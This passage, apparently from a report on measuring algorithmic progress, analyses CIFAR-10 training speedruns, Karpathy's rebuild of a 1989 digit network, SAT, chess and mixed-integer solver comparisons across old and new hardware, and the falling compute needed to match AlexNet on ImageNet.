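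The organisers also analysed the top CIFAR-10 entry of the first round by removing its features one at a time. They concluded in Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* (2018) that its speed required the combination of hardware with 16-bit arithmetic, software that could use it, and changes to the training method such as large batches. This makes it hard to divide the credit between them. They could do the analysis only because every CIFAR-10 entrant had published code, which the rules didn't require.

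### Page's program and the A100 records

After DAWNBench closed, the race continued informally on one A100. A developer known as tysam-code started with a careful copy of Page's program and reports in *hlb-cifar10* having cut its time from 18.1 seconds to just under 6.3. The release notes list intermediate times of roughly 12.3, 9.9, 7.7, 7.0 and 6.8 seconds. Many of the changes made the network smaller. For example, tysam-code reduced the first layer's filters from 3 by 3 pixels to 2 by 2 and removed the border of extra pixels around the image, which shrank that layer's maps from 32 by 32 to 31 by 31 and made the later ones smaller too. One of the largest savings came from a simpler eight-layer network that tysam-code found by accident.

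The size of the advance over Page is uncertain because Page's 26 seconds were on a V100. Jordan's paper converts them to 10.4 seconds on an A100, which amounts to dividing by 2.5, the ratio of the two chips' advertised 16-bit speeds (312 trillion FLOP per second for the A100 and 125 trillion for the V100). The better figure is the roughly 15 seconds that Jordan (2023) had already measured by running Page's program on an A100, in *dawnbench_dpage.py*.

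The same file defines Page's network layer by layer, which makes it possible to count the operations. The forward pass takes about 380 million multiply-adds per image, so ten epochs of training take

380 million × 6 × 500,000 = 1.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs.

Jordan's 94% program uses 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, a little under a third of what Page's uses. Both programs train for about ten epochs, and the saving comes from Jordan's network, which needs only 118 million multiply-adds per image. Training time fell by more than the FLOPs did, from about 15 seconds to 3.29 seconds, and the remaining factor of 1.4 comes from better utilisation. The efficiency gain at 94% in the five years after Page's program was therefore about 3.2-fold, much less than the contest's headline times might suggest.

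Jordan's program was 1.9 times as fast as tysam-code's, or 1.6 times as fast without the compiler. *CIFAR-10 Airbench* (Jordan, 2024) lists a later version that takes 2.59 seconds with Muon, a new optimizer that soon proved useful for language models. Hiverge, an AI company, brought the time down to 1.98 seconds, just under tysam-code's goal of two seconds. An AI agent has since reached about 1.83 seconds.

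### What each feature saves

Jordan builds the 94% program from a plain baseline by adding one feature at a time, each time shortening the training until average accuracy falls back to 94%.

| Program | Epochs | Seconds | Epochs saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45 | 18.3 | |
| + whitened first layer | 21 | 8.0 | 24 |
| + identity initialisation | 18 | 6.8 | 3 |
| + faster bias learning | 13.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
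| + Lookahead | 12.0 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| + multi-crop evaluation | 10.8 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| + alternating flip | 9.9 | 3.83 | 0.9 |
| + compilation | 9.9 | 3.29 | 0 |

An epoch takes about 0.4 seconds in every row but the last, so nearly all the time saved before compilation comes from training for fewer epochs.

The baseline already has the small network and a well-tuned standard optimizer. It trains on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images. At 45 epochs it uses about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, a sixth of the estimate for the 2011 program, so a large part of the progress since 2011 is already built into the baseline.

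*Whitening* sets the first layer's filters before training starts. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so raw pixel values largely repeat one another, and an ordinary network has to learn to pick out the differences. Jordan's program instead calculates filters from the training images. It collects 2 by 2 patches, each with 12 numbers (four pixels in three colours), and finds 12 filters whose outputs are uncorrelated and vary by equal amounts. It then adds the negatives of these 12 filters, because the next operation suppresses most negative values and would otherwise discard information. The filters stay fixed during training, but each filter's bias, a constant added to its output, is trained for the first three epochs.

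The other convolutions use identity initialisation. Layers normally start with random parameters, so a signal is scrambled after passing through several of them. In this program, part of each layer starts by copying its input unchanged, and any remaining filters start at random.

The next feature is a learning rate 64 times higher for the biases that batch normalization adds after its rescaling step. It saves 4.5 epochs, which is remarkable for a change to a single number.

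Lookahead keeps a second, slowly moving copy of the parameters. After several ordinary steps, it moves the slow copy part of the way toward the fast one and restarts the fast one from there. This smooths out some of the randomness of training on small batches.

Multi-crop evaluation averages the network's outputs over six views of each test image, where the baseline uses two. This lets a slightly worse network reach 94%, so it moves some of the work from training to testing rather than improving training itself. More views would raise accuracy further, but Jordan found that they took more time than they saved.

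*Alternating flip* is the one new idea in the paper. Training programs commonly flip each image left to right with probability one half in every epoch. Over two consecutive epochs, on average half the images appear in the same orientation twice, so 50,000 images yield 75,000 different inputs out of a possible 100,000. Jordan's program flips images at random only in the first epoch and then alternates, so any two consecutive epochs contain all 100,000.

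The table does not list the techniques in the order they were discovered. Whitening and faster bias learning come from Page's 2019 program, while identity initialisation and Lookahead follow tysam-code's 2023 program. That is why Page needed only ten epochs in 2019 while Jordan's 2024 baseline needs 45. The 2024 speedup over the previous record was 1.9-fold, rather than the 5.6-fold the table would suggest if read as a history of recent progress.

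Lookahead's history also shows why such measurements are necessary. In *Recent Releases of hlb-cifar10*, tysam-code wrote in the notes for the 7.7-second version that a Lookahead-like procedure gave a good boost to accuracy, but a bug had stopped it from changing the network at all. The record time was real, but the explanation was wrong, and tysam-code corrected it in the next release after making the feature work.

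### Savings that add up

Jordan also tested most of the features by removing each one from the finished program. Adding identity initialisation to the whitened baseline reduces the epochs needed from 21 to 18, a saving of 3. Removing it from the finished program raises the epochs needed from 9.9 to 12.8, a difference of 2.9. The other features tested also save about as many epochs in the finished program as in the baseline, except for multi-crop evaluation. Jordan found this surprising, because the whitened baseline trains for more than twice as long and a feature might be expected to save more there.

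If savings add in this way, the percentage a feature saves depends on how many epochs training took before it was added. The next table uses the epoch savings from the build-up above and assumes that each feature saves the same number of epochs regardless of the order in which features are added. This is only a rough approximation for multi-crop evaluation.

| Feature | Epochs saved | Speedup if added first | Speedup if added last |
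|---|---|---|---|
| Identity initialisation | 3.0 | 21 ÷ 18 = 1.17 | 12.9 ÷ 9.9 = 1.30 |
| Faster bias learning | 4.5 | 21 ÷ 16.5 = 1.27 | 14.4 ÷ 9.9 = 1.45 |
| Lookahead | 1.5 | 21 ÷ 19.5 = 1.08 | 11.4 ÷ 9.9 = 1.15 |
| Multi-crop evaluation | 1.2 | 21 ÷ 19.8 = 1.06 | 11.1 ÷ 9.9 = 1.12 |
| Alternating flip | 0.9 | 21 ÷ 20.1 = 1.04 | 10.8 ÷ 9.9 = 1.09 |
| Product of the five | | 1.77 | 2.67 |

Together, the five features speed up training by a factor of 21 ÷ 9.9 = 2.12. Adding each feature to the old program on its own and multiplying the speedups gives 1.77, which is too low. Removing each feature from the new program on its own and multiplying the slowdowns gives 2.67, which is too high. On a logarithmic scale, where successive speedups add, identity initialisation accounts for about a fifth of the total speedup if it is added first and about a third if it is added last.

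Whitening's share of the improvement is similarly ambiguous. It accounts for 24 of the 35 epochs saved between the baseline and the finished program, or 68%. But in the same runs, it accounts for a 2.1-fold speedup out of a total of 4.5-fold, which is half on a logarithmic scale.

Papers usually report an improvement as a percentage over whatever program was current, so anyone who combines percentages from several papers should expect errors like these. But the additive pattern can't hold in general, because a feature can't save more epochs than the program has left. Jordan also tested only a handful of features, on one network at one target, and the paper doesn't report the effect of removing whitening, by far the largest item, from the finished program.

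### Fewer FLOPs, same seconds

Entrants compete to reduce training time, but time and FLOPs don't always fall together. Jordan's paper and repository report both for a series of programs run on a single A100. Utilisation here is relative to the chip's peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second.

| Program | FLOPs | Seconds | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94%, paper | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ | 3.29 | 35% |
| 94%, same program in the repository | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ | 3.09 | 37% |
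| 94%, with Muon | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 2.59 | 36% |
| 96%, paper | 7.2 × 10¹⁵ | 46.3 | 50% |
| 96%, revised | 4.9 × 10¹⁵ | 34.7 | 45% |
| 96%, with data filtering | 3.1 × 10¹⁵ | 27.3 | 36% |
| 96%, standard ResNet-18 | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 420 | 25% |

At 94%, the program in the paper uses 1.24 times as many FLOPs as the Muon version and takes 1.27 times as long. These ratios are close partly by luck. The repository lists a shorter time for the paper's program, 3.09 seconds, probably because of newer software, and compared with that time the Muon version is only 1.19 times as fast.

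At 96% accuracy, FLOPs fell by a factor of 2.3 but time by only 1.7, because utilisation dropped from 50% to 36%. The last of these programs trains on a selection of the images. A small experiment in Jordan's repository shows why selection can help. A network trained on a random 60% of the images reaches about 93%, while one trained on the 60% that an earlier network was least confident about reaches about 94%.

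Jordan found that shrinking some of the 96% program's filters from 3 by 3 to 2 by 2, and training for 45 epochs instead of 40 to compensate, lowers the FLOPs by almost 20% but doesn't reduce the training time on the A100. A layer-by-layer count gives a similar saving if the smaller filters are also applied without padding. Each image then takes 28% fewer operations, and the extra epochs reduce the saving to 19%. Jordan also reports that smaller batches save FLOPs without saving time.

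This is because a chip does much besides multiplying. Stanford DAWN found that all the CIFAR-10 entries it analysed ran far below the chips' peak speed. They did little arithmetic for each byte they fetched from memory, partly because the images are so small. By the 7-second version of tysam-code's program, pooling, which only picks the largest of several numbers and adds almost nothing to a FLOP count, took almost as long as all the convolutions together.

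A race against the clock favours changes that suit one chip, and contestants will pass over a method that reduces FLOPs but not training time. So the training compute of a record-holding program is an upper limit on what known methods need to reach the same accuracy. By Jordan's own account, that limit was about a fifth too high for 96% accuracy in early 2024.

### Other targets and other images

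The straight line that Jordan's three original programs form on logarithmic scales, with 20 times the compute for a 4% error rate as for 6%, means that

training compute ∝ error rate^−7.2.

By this rule, halving the error rate would take about 150 times the compute. However, the rule is based on only three points. The repository also has a program for 93%. According to a comment in the code, it needs roughly a quarter of the 94% program's FLOPs and about 40% less time, but counting the layers defined in the code gives about half the FLOPs, or 1.8 × 10¹⁴. The line through the three points predicts 1.2 × 10¹⁴. Jordan may have tuned the 93% program less carefully, or the line may flatten at lower accuracies.

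The later programs also changed how steeply compute rises with target accuracy. In the newest pair of programs on Jordan's page, 96% takes 11 times the compute of 94%, down from 20 times. The improvement made after the paper was 2.3-fold at 96% and 1.24-fold at 94%. Data filtering produced part of the gain at 96% and Muon produced the gain at 94%, so this isn't a test of a single method at two targets, but it shows how much a claim about one year's progress can depend on the choice of target.

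Because the relationship is so steep, a lucky run can make a program appear to need much less compute than it does. DAWNBench listed one time and one accuracy for each entry, and its organisers wondered whether entrants might submit their luckiest run. When they reran the leading entries, nearly all reached the target consistently. The less stable ones were Wide ResNets, the type of network fast.ai had used. The accuracy of Jordan's program varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.13 points, so a version that averaged 93.8% would still reach 94% about once in 17 tries. Averaging 93.8% instead of 94% saves roughly 15 to 20% of the training compute, more than several of the features above save. The later rule that the mean must reach 94% removes the incentive to submit a lucky run.

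The 96% program was also competitive with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, CINIC-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, which is some evidence that these methods are not specific to CIFAR-10. Its lead on CIFAR-100 was as large when both programs trained with a random square of each image masked out, at 79.8% against 78.0%. However, the speedrun program averages its predictions over several views of each test image, and Jordan thinks ResNet-18 would probably win if it did the same, though ResNet-18 takes 5 to 10 times as long to train. The tests are therefore poor evidence that the speedrun program is the better method at any given accuracy.

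A rougher check by tysam-code gave a similar result. The 7.7-second program, run with the same settings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, roughly matched the best published results of about 2015 on both datasets. A wider network trained for longer came close to the best results of early 2016 on both.

Individual features transfer less evenly. Jordan estimates that alternating flip gives the 94% program a 5% speedup at 10 epochs with averaging over test views, and 15% without it. At 40 epochs the speedup is over 36% with or without averaging. At 10 epochs with averaging and masked training images, it is only 1%. These estimates rest on curves fitted to small differences in accuracy. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 trained on lightly cropped photographs reached 65.9% in 16 epochs with alternating flip, slightly more than it reached in 20 epochs with random flips. With heavier cropping, flipping the images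 made no difference, whether alternating or random.

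## Old programs rerun on new computers

The earlier comparison of CIFAR-10 programs from 2011 and 2024 used arithmetic to estimate how each would have run on the other's chip. A swap experiment tests this directly by taking a program and a computer from each period and running all four combinations.

| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | starting point | adds better hardware |
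| New program | adds better methods | adds both |

Running both programs on both computers measures each effect twice. If the new program is 10 times as fast as the old one on both computers, the effects of hardware and method can be separated. If it is 10 times as fast on the old computer and 100 times as fast on the new one, part of the gain comes from combining the new program with the new computer, and any division of the credit is arbitrary. Researchers rarely test all four combinations, because old computers break and old programs stop working on modern systems.

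### A digit recogniser from 1989

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues published a network that read handwritten digits from zip codes. It had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 greyscale images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training made 23 passes through those images and took three days on a Sun workstation. The network got 5.00% of its 2,007 test images wrong.

Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it in 2022 and trained it in about 90 seconds on a MacBook Air, nearly 3,000 times as fast. At 64,000 multiply-adds per image, the run takes

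64,000 × 6 × 167,693 = 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs,

so the Sun managed about 250,000 FLOP per second and the laptop about 700 million. An A100 was slower than the laptop, because the network is tiny and updates its parameters after every image.

This was a reconstruction, since the original images seem to be lost. Karpathy used shrunken MNIST digits instead, guessed some details of the design and used a simpler optimizer. The rebuilt network had an error rate of 4.09%, which is 0.9 percentage points lower than the published result. That difference is larger than the gains from some of the modern improvements Karpathy then added one after another. The last column is the original three days multiplied by the increase in passes.

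| Program | Passes | Test error | Days on the Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 23 | 4.09% | 3 |
| + cross-entropy loss | 23 | 4.38% | 3 |
| + AdamW | 23 | 3.59% | 3 |
| + shifted images | 60 | 2.19% | 8 |
| + dropout and ReLU | 80 | 1.59% | 10 |

The 1989 network learned to output +1 for the right digit and −1 for the others. Karpathy replaced this objective with cross-entropy, the −ln(p) loss that language models use, which removed every error on the training images but added six on the test images. He also switched to AdamW, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, and then shifted training images by up to one pixel. He added dropout, which discourages memorising by setting a random quarter of the values entering one layer to zero during training. ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, did little when he tried it alone.

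Only the new loss and optimizer needed no more than the original 23 training passes, and together they reduced the number of misclassified test images by ten. The larger gains needed 2.6 to 3.5 times as much training. LeCun's group could probably have trained for that long, since it meant waiting a week and a half instead of three days. Extra passes alone barely helped the old method, so the compute it would need to reach a 1.59% error rate is undefined, and so is the efficiency gain at that score.

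Other modern ideas would have been little use in 1989 even to someone who knew them. Batch normalization and residual connections, which let a signal skip past layers, mainly help much larger networks. A miniature vision transformer with roughly the same FLOPs did worse than the convolutional network. Karpathy expected further progress to require a larger network and a bigger computer, but he didn't train a larger network to test this. Jordan's program for reaching 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 would have taken about 46 years at the speed of the Sun workstation.

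More training data also lowered the error rate. With 50,000 images and 100 passes, the old method reached 2.74% and the modern version 1.25%. Karpathy points out that extra data wouldn't have slowed the finished network down. Training would have taken longer, though. The old method's longer run processes 30 times as many images as the original, which would have taken three months on the Sun workstation.

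The share of the improvement credited to modern methods again depends on the order of the changes. On a logarithmic scale, they account for 80% of the fall in error from 4.09% to 1.25% if they come before the extra data, and 66% if they come after it. Shifting the images partly substitutes for collecting more of them, so it helps less when there are already many.

### Twenty years of SAT solvers

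Programs that solve logic and optimisation problems exactly are easier to compare this way than neural networks. They need no training data, because the problem file contains everything relevant, and their answers are either right or wrong. An old solver with enough memory will usually find the answer eventually, so a comparison can focus on running time. With a neural network, changing the dataset can change the accuracy and how much each method helps, and an old method may never reach a newer one's score.

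The SAT problem asks whether any way of setting a formula's variables to true or false makes the whole formula true. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran both old and new SAT solvers on both an old and a new computer in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. Their old computer was a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999, and the new one had Intel Xeon processors from 2019 running at 3 GHz. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. The table gives the number solved.

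| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| *Any of the three old solvers* | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCal (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| *Any of the three new solvers* | 124 | 198 |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one, solving an average of 94 problems against 80. The new solver won in eight of the nine possible pairings of a new solver with an old one, although Fichte and colleagues count only seven. Each group had 124 problems that at least one of its solvers could solve.

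Starting from an average of 53 problems solved, new hardware alone added 27 and new solvers alone added 41, but both together added 138. About half of the total improvement therefore appeared only when both changed. This doesn't prove that the speedups interact, because the number of problems solved can jump when many of them are only slightly too hard for a solver.

The results for individual solvers are better evidence that programs suit the computers of their time. MapleSat19 was the best solver on the new computer but the worst of the three new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation, but suspected that its data structures and heavy tuning for modern hardware were the cause. Twenty years of hardware progress let Grasp, the oldest program, solve only three more problems, while siege solved 56 more.

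Some of the advantage of new solvers may come from better programming. To compare the algorithms more directly, Fichte and colleagues also ran solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style. His version of the main method from the early 1990s solved 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one. His version of its successor, which learns from dead ends in the search, solved 31 on the old computer and 98 on the new one. Without a separate program to simplify the problems first, the older algorithm gained almost nothing from faster hardware. With one, it solved 45 on the new computer.

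The new solvers were built with modern compilers and ran on the old computer under a modern operating system, so the "method" side also includes two decades of progress in compilers and operating systems. Fichte and colleagues left out parallel solvers and recent competition problems that were too large for the old machine. Both choices probably understate what new programs and new computers can do together.

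### Chess programs adapted to bigger computers

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to measure this effect in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). He divided progress in computer chess into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers, and he proposed two matches to separate them. The first would measure how little computation a new program needs to beat an old one running on old hardware. The second would measure how much computation the old program needs to match the new one running on new hardware. If the new program needed a hundredth as much computation as the old one in the first match, and the old program needed 10,000 times as much as the new one in the second, the new program would be 100 times as efficient at the old level of play, and adaptation would account for the other factor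 of 100.

A forum contributor called hippke, who had already run modern programs at old speeds, tested the old program Rebel 6 on modern hardware in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Rebel's Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength, was 2415 on a 1994 Pentium and about 2689 on modern hardware, where the modern program Stockfish 13 was rated 3630. New hardware thus closed 274 points of the 1,215-point gap, or 23%. The estimate is uncertain by about 63 points because it is based on 1,911 games in which Rebel drew 18 and won none. It also measures the effect of hardware by the old program's improvement, which gives software the largest possible share of the gap if newer programs make better use of extra computation.

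Neural networks complicate the swap in chess as well. A commenter on Christiano's proposal objected that the strongest engines use networks trained on huge numbers of games, and that nobody could have done this training on 20-year-old chips. An old computer might run the finished network and play well, but computation done elsewhere to train the network would then be counted as software progress. Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge gained through such computation, or at least measure its influence, and suggested using a version of Stockfish from before a network was added.

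### Mixed-integer programming

Mixed-integer programs are optimisation problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many ships to send or whether to close a coal mine. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports the largest speedup from better methods in any of these cases. In 2007, Bixby ran twelve versions of CPLEX, a commercial solver first released for such problems in 1991, on 1,892 real-world problems. All the runs used identical modern machines, with a limit of 30,000 seconds per problem. The test included no old computers, so it provides only the new-computer results for the swap.

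Bixby calculated the average speedup (a geometric mean) between each pair of consecutive CPLEX versions and multiplied these averages together, which gave a total speedup of more than 29,000-fold. The largest step, more than tenfold, came in 1998, when the developers added ideas that theorists had published over the previous thirty years. A newer solver, Gurobi, started at about the same speed as the last CPLEX version and became 16.2 times faster by 2012. Multiplying the CPLEX and Gurobi gains gives a speedup of about 470,000-fold, or nearly 19 doublings in 21 years. Hernandez and Brown describe this as a doubling every 13 months and put the hardware gain over the same period at about 1,500-fold.

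Bixby was the chief executive of Gurobi and had a commercial reason to show rapid progress. The time limit, however, makes the measured speedup too small, because a problem that would have taken an old version a month counts as 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours.

Bixby multiplied the speedups between consecutive versions, but left out of each step any problem that neither version solved. Suppose two early versions both fail on 80 of 100 problems, and the later one is 10 times as fast on the other 20. Bixby's method gives a tenfold speedup for that step, but the geometric mean over all 100 problems, with failures counted at the time limit, is only 10^0.2, or about 1.6. The omissions also mean that different steps can use different problems. If every step had used the same ones, the intermediate times would cancel and the product would equal a direct comparison of the first and last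 versions.

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) reports that Andrea Lodi made that direct comparison on 1,734 problems, using the first and last of Bixby's CPLEX versions, and found a speedup of 67.9. Lodi's and Bixby's problem collections differ somewhat, but the omitted problems probably explain most of the gap between 67.9 and Bixby's 29,000. Lodi's figure understates the speedup because the old version ran out of time on most problems. Bixby's figure covers a series of improvements, each measured on the problems solvable at the time, and no fixed set of problems in his test became 29,000 times faster on average.

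Very large speedups do occur when there is no time limit. Gurobi (2015) reports that, on a single Pentium 4, one production-planning problem took 29.8 days with the 1988 version of CPLEX and 59.1 seconds with the 2003 version, a factor of 43,500. But this was a linear program, whose variables don't have to be whole numbers, and a company presenting its field's progress has reason to pick a striking example.

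Koch and colleagues separated hardware gains from algorithmic gains over a later period. They ran the best solvers from about 2001 and from 2020 on the same modern computer, and the newer ones were about 50 times as fast on mixed-integer problems that both could solve within a day. Old code ran about 20 times as fast on the modern computer as on a Pentium III. Multiplying the two factors gives a combined speedup of about 1,000, but the new solvers could not be tested on the old computer because they were built for 64-bit machines.

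A factor of 50 in twenty years is a doubling about every three and a half years, much slower than Bixby's 13 months. Koch and colleagues' period starts after the big step of 1998, and their average covers only problems that the old solvers could already solve. In a standard collection of 240 problems, there were 149 that no old solver could solve in a full day, while the new solvers typically needed under two minutes. If each failure is counted as taking the full time limit, the speedup on this collection is 37 with a limit of one hour and 335 with a limit of 24 hours. Koch and colleagues therefore report the factor of 50 and the newly solvable problems separately.

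Exact solvers can also overfit to a benchmark. Koch, Achterberg and colleagues (2010), in *MIPLIB 2010*, warn that users tend to work with problems they can already solve, so developers tune their programs to those. Commercial pressure can add to the problem. Mittelmann (2019), in *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, reports that at a 2018 conference Gurobi advertised speedups over its rivals based on 99 of the 240 problems in a new benchmark, and apologised before the conference ended. Its two main competitors then withdrew from Mittelmann's tests.

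### Six domains

Much of the earlier evidence on software progress came from subtracting hardware's estimated contribution instead of rerunning old programs on new computers. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) collected records for SAT, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation and machine learning. Where the data allowed, Grace estimated how much of the improvement faster hardware could explain and credited the rest to algorithms. Grace concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware.

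The quality of the evidence varies by case. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and noisy estimates suggest that about half of the gain came from hardware. The largest number anyone had factored grew by 5.5 digits a year for two decades, but computing power grew ten-thousandfold in that time, and Grace could not tell how much of the progress it explained. In machine learning, accuracy had mostly improved by smaller and smaller amounts, although progress on some vision tasks had recently sped up.

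Grace recommends treating many of the estimates as optimistic, because people notice and measure the areas that are improving quickly. SAT shows how much the choice of problems can matter. Across 189 comparisons of industrial and handcrafted problems reused in successive competitions between 2007 and 2011, the best time fell by an average of 19% a year on similar hardware. For one of the problems that an expert picked in hindsight to illustrate progress, the time fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996.

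## ImageNet: the falling compute needed to match AlexNet

Grace had estimated algorithmic progress by subtracting what hardware could explain from total progress. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured it more directly for image networks. They trained newer networks until each reached the score of AlexNet, a famous network from 2012, and counted the FLOPs this took. By 2019, a network could match AlexNet with 44 times less training compute, so the compute needed had halved about every 16 months.

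Like a speedrun, this method fixes the dataset and the score. But the people who designed the newer networks were trying to improve final accuracy or make networks small enough for a phone, not to reach AlexNet's score as quickly as possible.

The ImageNet competition provided about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers often report top-5 accuracy, the share of test images whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) write in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* that the 2010 winner, which didn't use deep learning, had a top-5 error rate of 28.2%. AlexNet's error rate was 16.4%.

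### From 90 epochs to four

Hernandez and Brown mostly used public implementations of well-known networks with their suggested settings. Their target of 79.1% top-5 accuracy is what their own implementation of AlexNet reached after 90 epochs. The original AlexNet paper reports 83.0%, possibly because that figure comes from averaging predictions over several views of each image.

The table below shows the networks that set efficiency records, plus VGG-11 and ResNet-50 for comparison. The last column is the product of the two before it, apart from rounding.

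| Network | Epochs to match AlexNet | Multiply-adds per image (billions) | Training compute (FLOPs) | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from fewer FLOPs per epoch | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 90 | 0.77 | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| VGG-11 (2014) | 12 | 7.98 | 7.4 × 10¹⁷ | 7.5 | 0.10 | 0.7 |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 8 | 2.00 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-50 (2015) | 8 | 3.86 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 11 | 0.20 | 2.2 |
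| MobileNet v1 (2017) | 11 | 0.57 | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 (2017) | 24 | 0.14 | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 20 | 0.14 | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 4 | 0.39 | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

Hernandez and Brown count a multiply-add as one operation, so their own totals are half of these, but the ratios are the same.

The networks saved compute in different ways. GoogLeNet needed only 8 epochs, though it used more than twice AlexNet's compute per image, while ShuffleNet used less than a fifth of AlexNet's compute per image over 20 or more epochs. EfficientNet-b0 is a moderately small network, but most of its gain comes from needing only 4 epochs. Hernandez and Brown call the saving in epochs "data efficiency", though the newer networks had just as many photographs to learn from and only went through them fewer times.

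It's harder to say which inventions produced the gain. Hernandez and Brown ran a few ablations and otherwise relied on what the networks' designers credited. Batch normalization had allowed another team to match the Inception network with 14 times fewer operations. GoogLeNet was 4.3 times as efficient as AlexNet, and its designers credited sparsity, which means leaving out many of the possible connections. EfficientNet, which came partly from an automated search over designs, was 1.8 times as efficient as ShuffleNet v2. These three factors multiply to 108, far more than the overall gain of 44, so they can't all be separate contributions to it.

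Some of the gain also came from using a network of a suitable size. ResNet-50 is bigger than it needs to be to match AlexNet, and when Hernandez and Brown reduced its depth, width and image resolution, it reached AlexNet's score with 2.1 times less compute.

### How the runs being compared change the answer

AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 epochs and needed 28 more to gain the last 0.3 points. If its designers had stopped at 62, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a gain of 30 instead of 44 for the same later networks.

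The result is just as sensitive to the other end of the comparison, because 4 epochs is such a small number. EfficientNet-b0's gain would have been 36 at 5 epochs and 30 at 6. Its designers supplied the 4-epoch figure from a run in which they shortened the warm-up, the opening period when the optimizer's steps grow to full size, from 5 epochs to 1. This was sensible for a run that would last only 4 epochs.

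The schedule for shrinking the optimizer's steps later in training had an even larger effect. AlexNet's schedule cut the step size tenfold every 30 epochs. With a schedule like that, many newer networks reached the target at exactly epoch 31, just after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown gave them a smooth schedule instead, which often raised measured efficiency two- to fourfold. If GoogLeNet had not reached the target until epoch 31, its measured gain would have been only 1.1-fold instead of 4.3-fold. AlexNet kept its original schedule. A better schedule is an improvement in method, so it's fair to count it, but part of the measured gain then comes from the schedule rather than the design of the networks.

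The halving time is less sensitive than the total gain to errors in the baseline, and even quite large errors leave it between about one and two years. A 44-fold gain over seven years (84 months) is 5.5 halvings, or one every 15 months (Hernandez and Brown give 16). The halving time would be 17 months for a 30-fold gain, 19 months for a 22-fold gain, and 24 months for an 11-fold gain.

Hernandez and Brown think their estimate of 44 is more likely too low than too high. Researchers had tuned AlexNet thoroughly for the accuracy it reached, but had done little to tune the newer networks to reach that accuracy quickly. The copy of AlexNet used as the baseline also started from better initial parameters than the original, which may have helped it.

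### A harder target

Hernandez and Brown worried that the rate would depend heavily on the chosen accuracy target, so they also looked at ResNet-50's 92.9% top-5 accuracy. EfficientNet-b1, a larger version of EfficientNet-b0, reached it in 71 epochs with a tenth of ResNet-50's compute. The compute needed had therefore halved every 17 months over about four years. They were surprised that this was so close to the 16 months for AlexNet's accuracy.

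OpenAI's published table for this comparison is inconsistent. It lists 17 units of compute for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1, a ratio of 23, but states a factor of 10. The 0.75 is probably wrong, because over 71 epochs it would mean that EfficientNet-b1 uses fewer operations per image than the smaller EfficientNet-b0. If both EfficientNets used the same number, and ResNet-50 trained for 90 epochs, the gain would be 12.5. EfficientNet-b1 should use more, so the true gain should be somewhat lower.

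Other tasks showed faster progress over shorter periods. In translation from English to French, the transformer matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute about three years later:

4.0 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) = 61,

where 0.20 is the part of its training run the transformer needed to draw level. AlphaZero matched an earlier go program, AlphaGo Zero, with 8 times less compute after about a year. OpenAI retrained its program for the video game Dota 2 with 5 times less compute after two months, though the first version had needed extra training because the game's makers kept changing the rules. Hernandez and Brown put less weight on the two games, since a single research group made each of those gains.

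### Why the price fell faster than the FLOPs

The DAWNBench contest's target for ImageNet was 93% top-5 accuracy, almost the same as ResNet-50's. The cost of reaching it fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. Hernandez and Brown date the $12.60 run to September 2017, but Stanford DAWN's full results date it to September 2018, eleven months after the $2,323 run.

The 184-fold reduction in cost and the tenfold reduction in FLOPs come from almost entirely different changes. The FLOPs saving comes from replacing ResNet-50 with EfficientNet, which no ImageNet entry in the contest used. The $12.60 run trained an ordinary ResNet-50, while the $2,323 run trained a ResNet-152, which needs about three times as many operations per image. If both ran for a similar number of epochs, the smaller network accounts for a factor of about 3, and other changes account for the remaining factor of about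 60.

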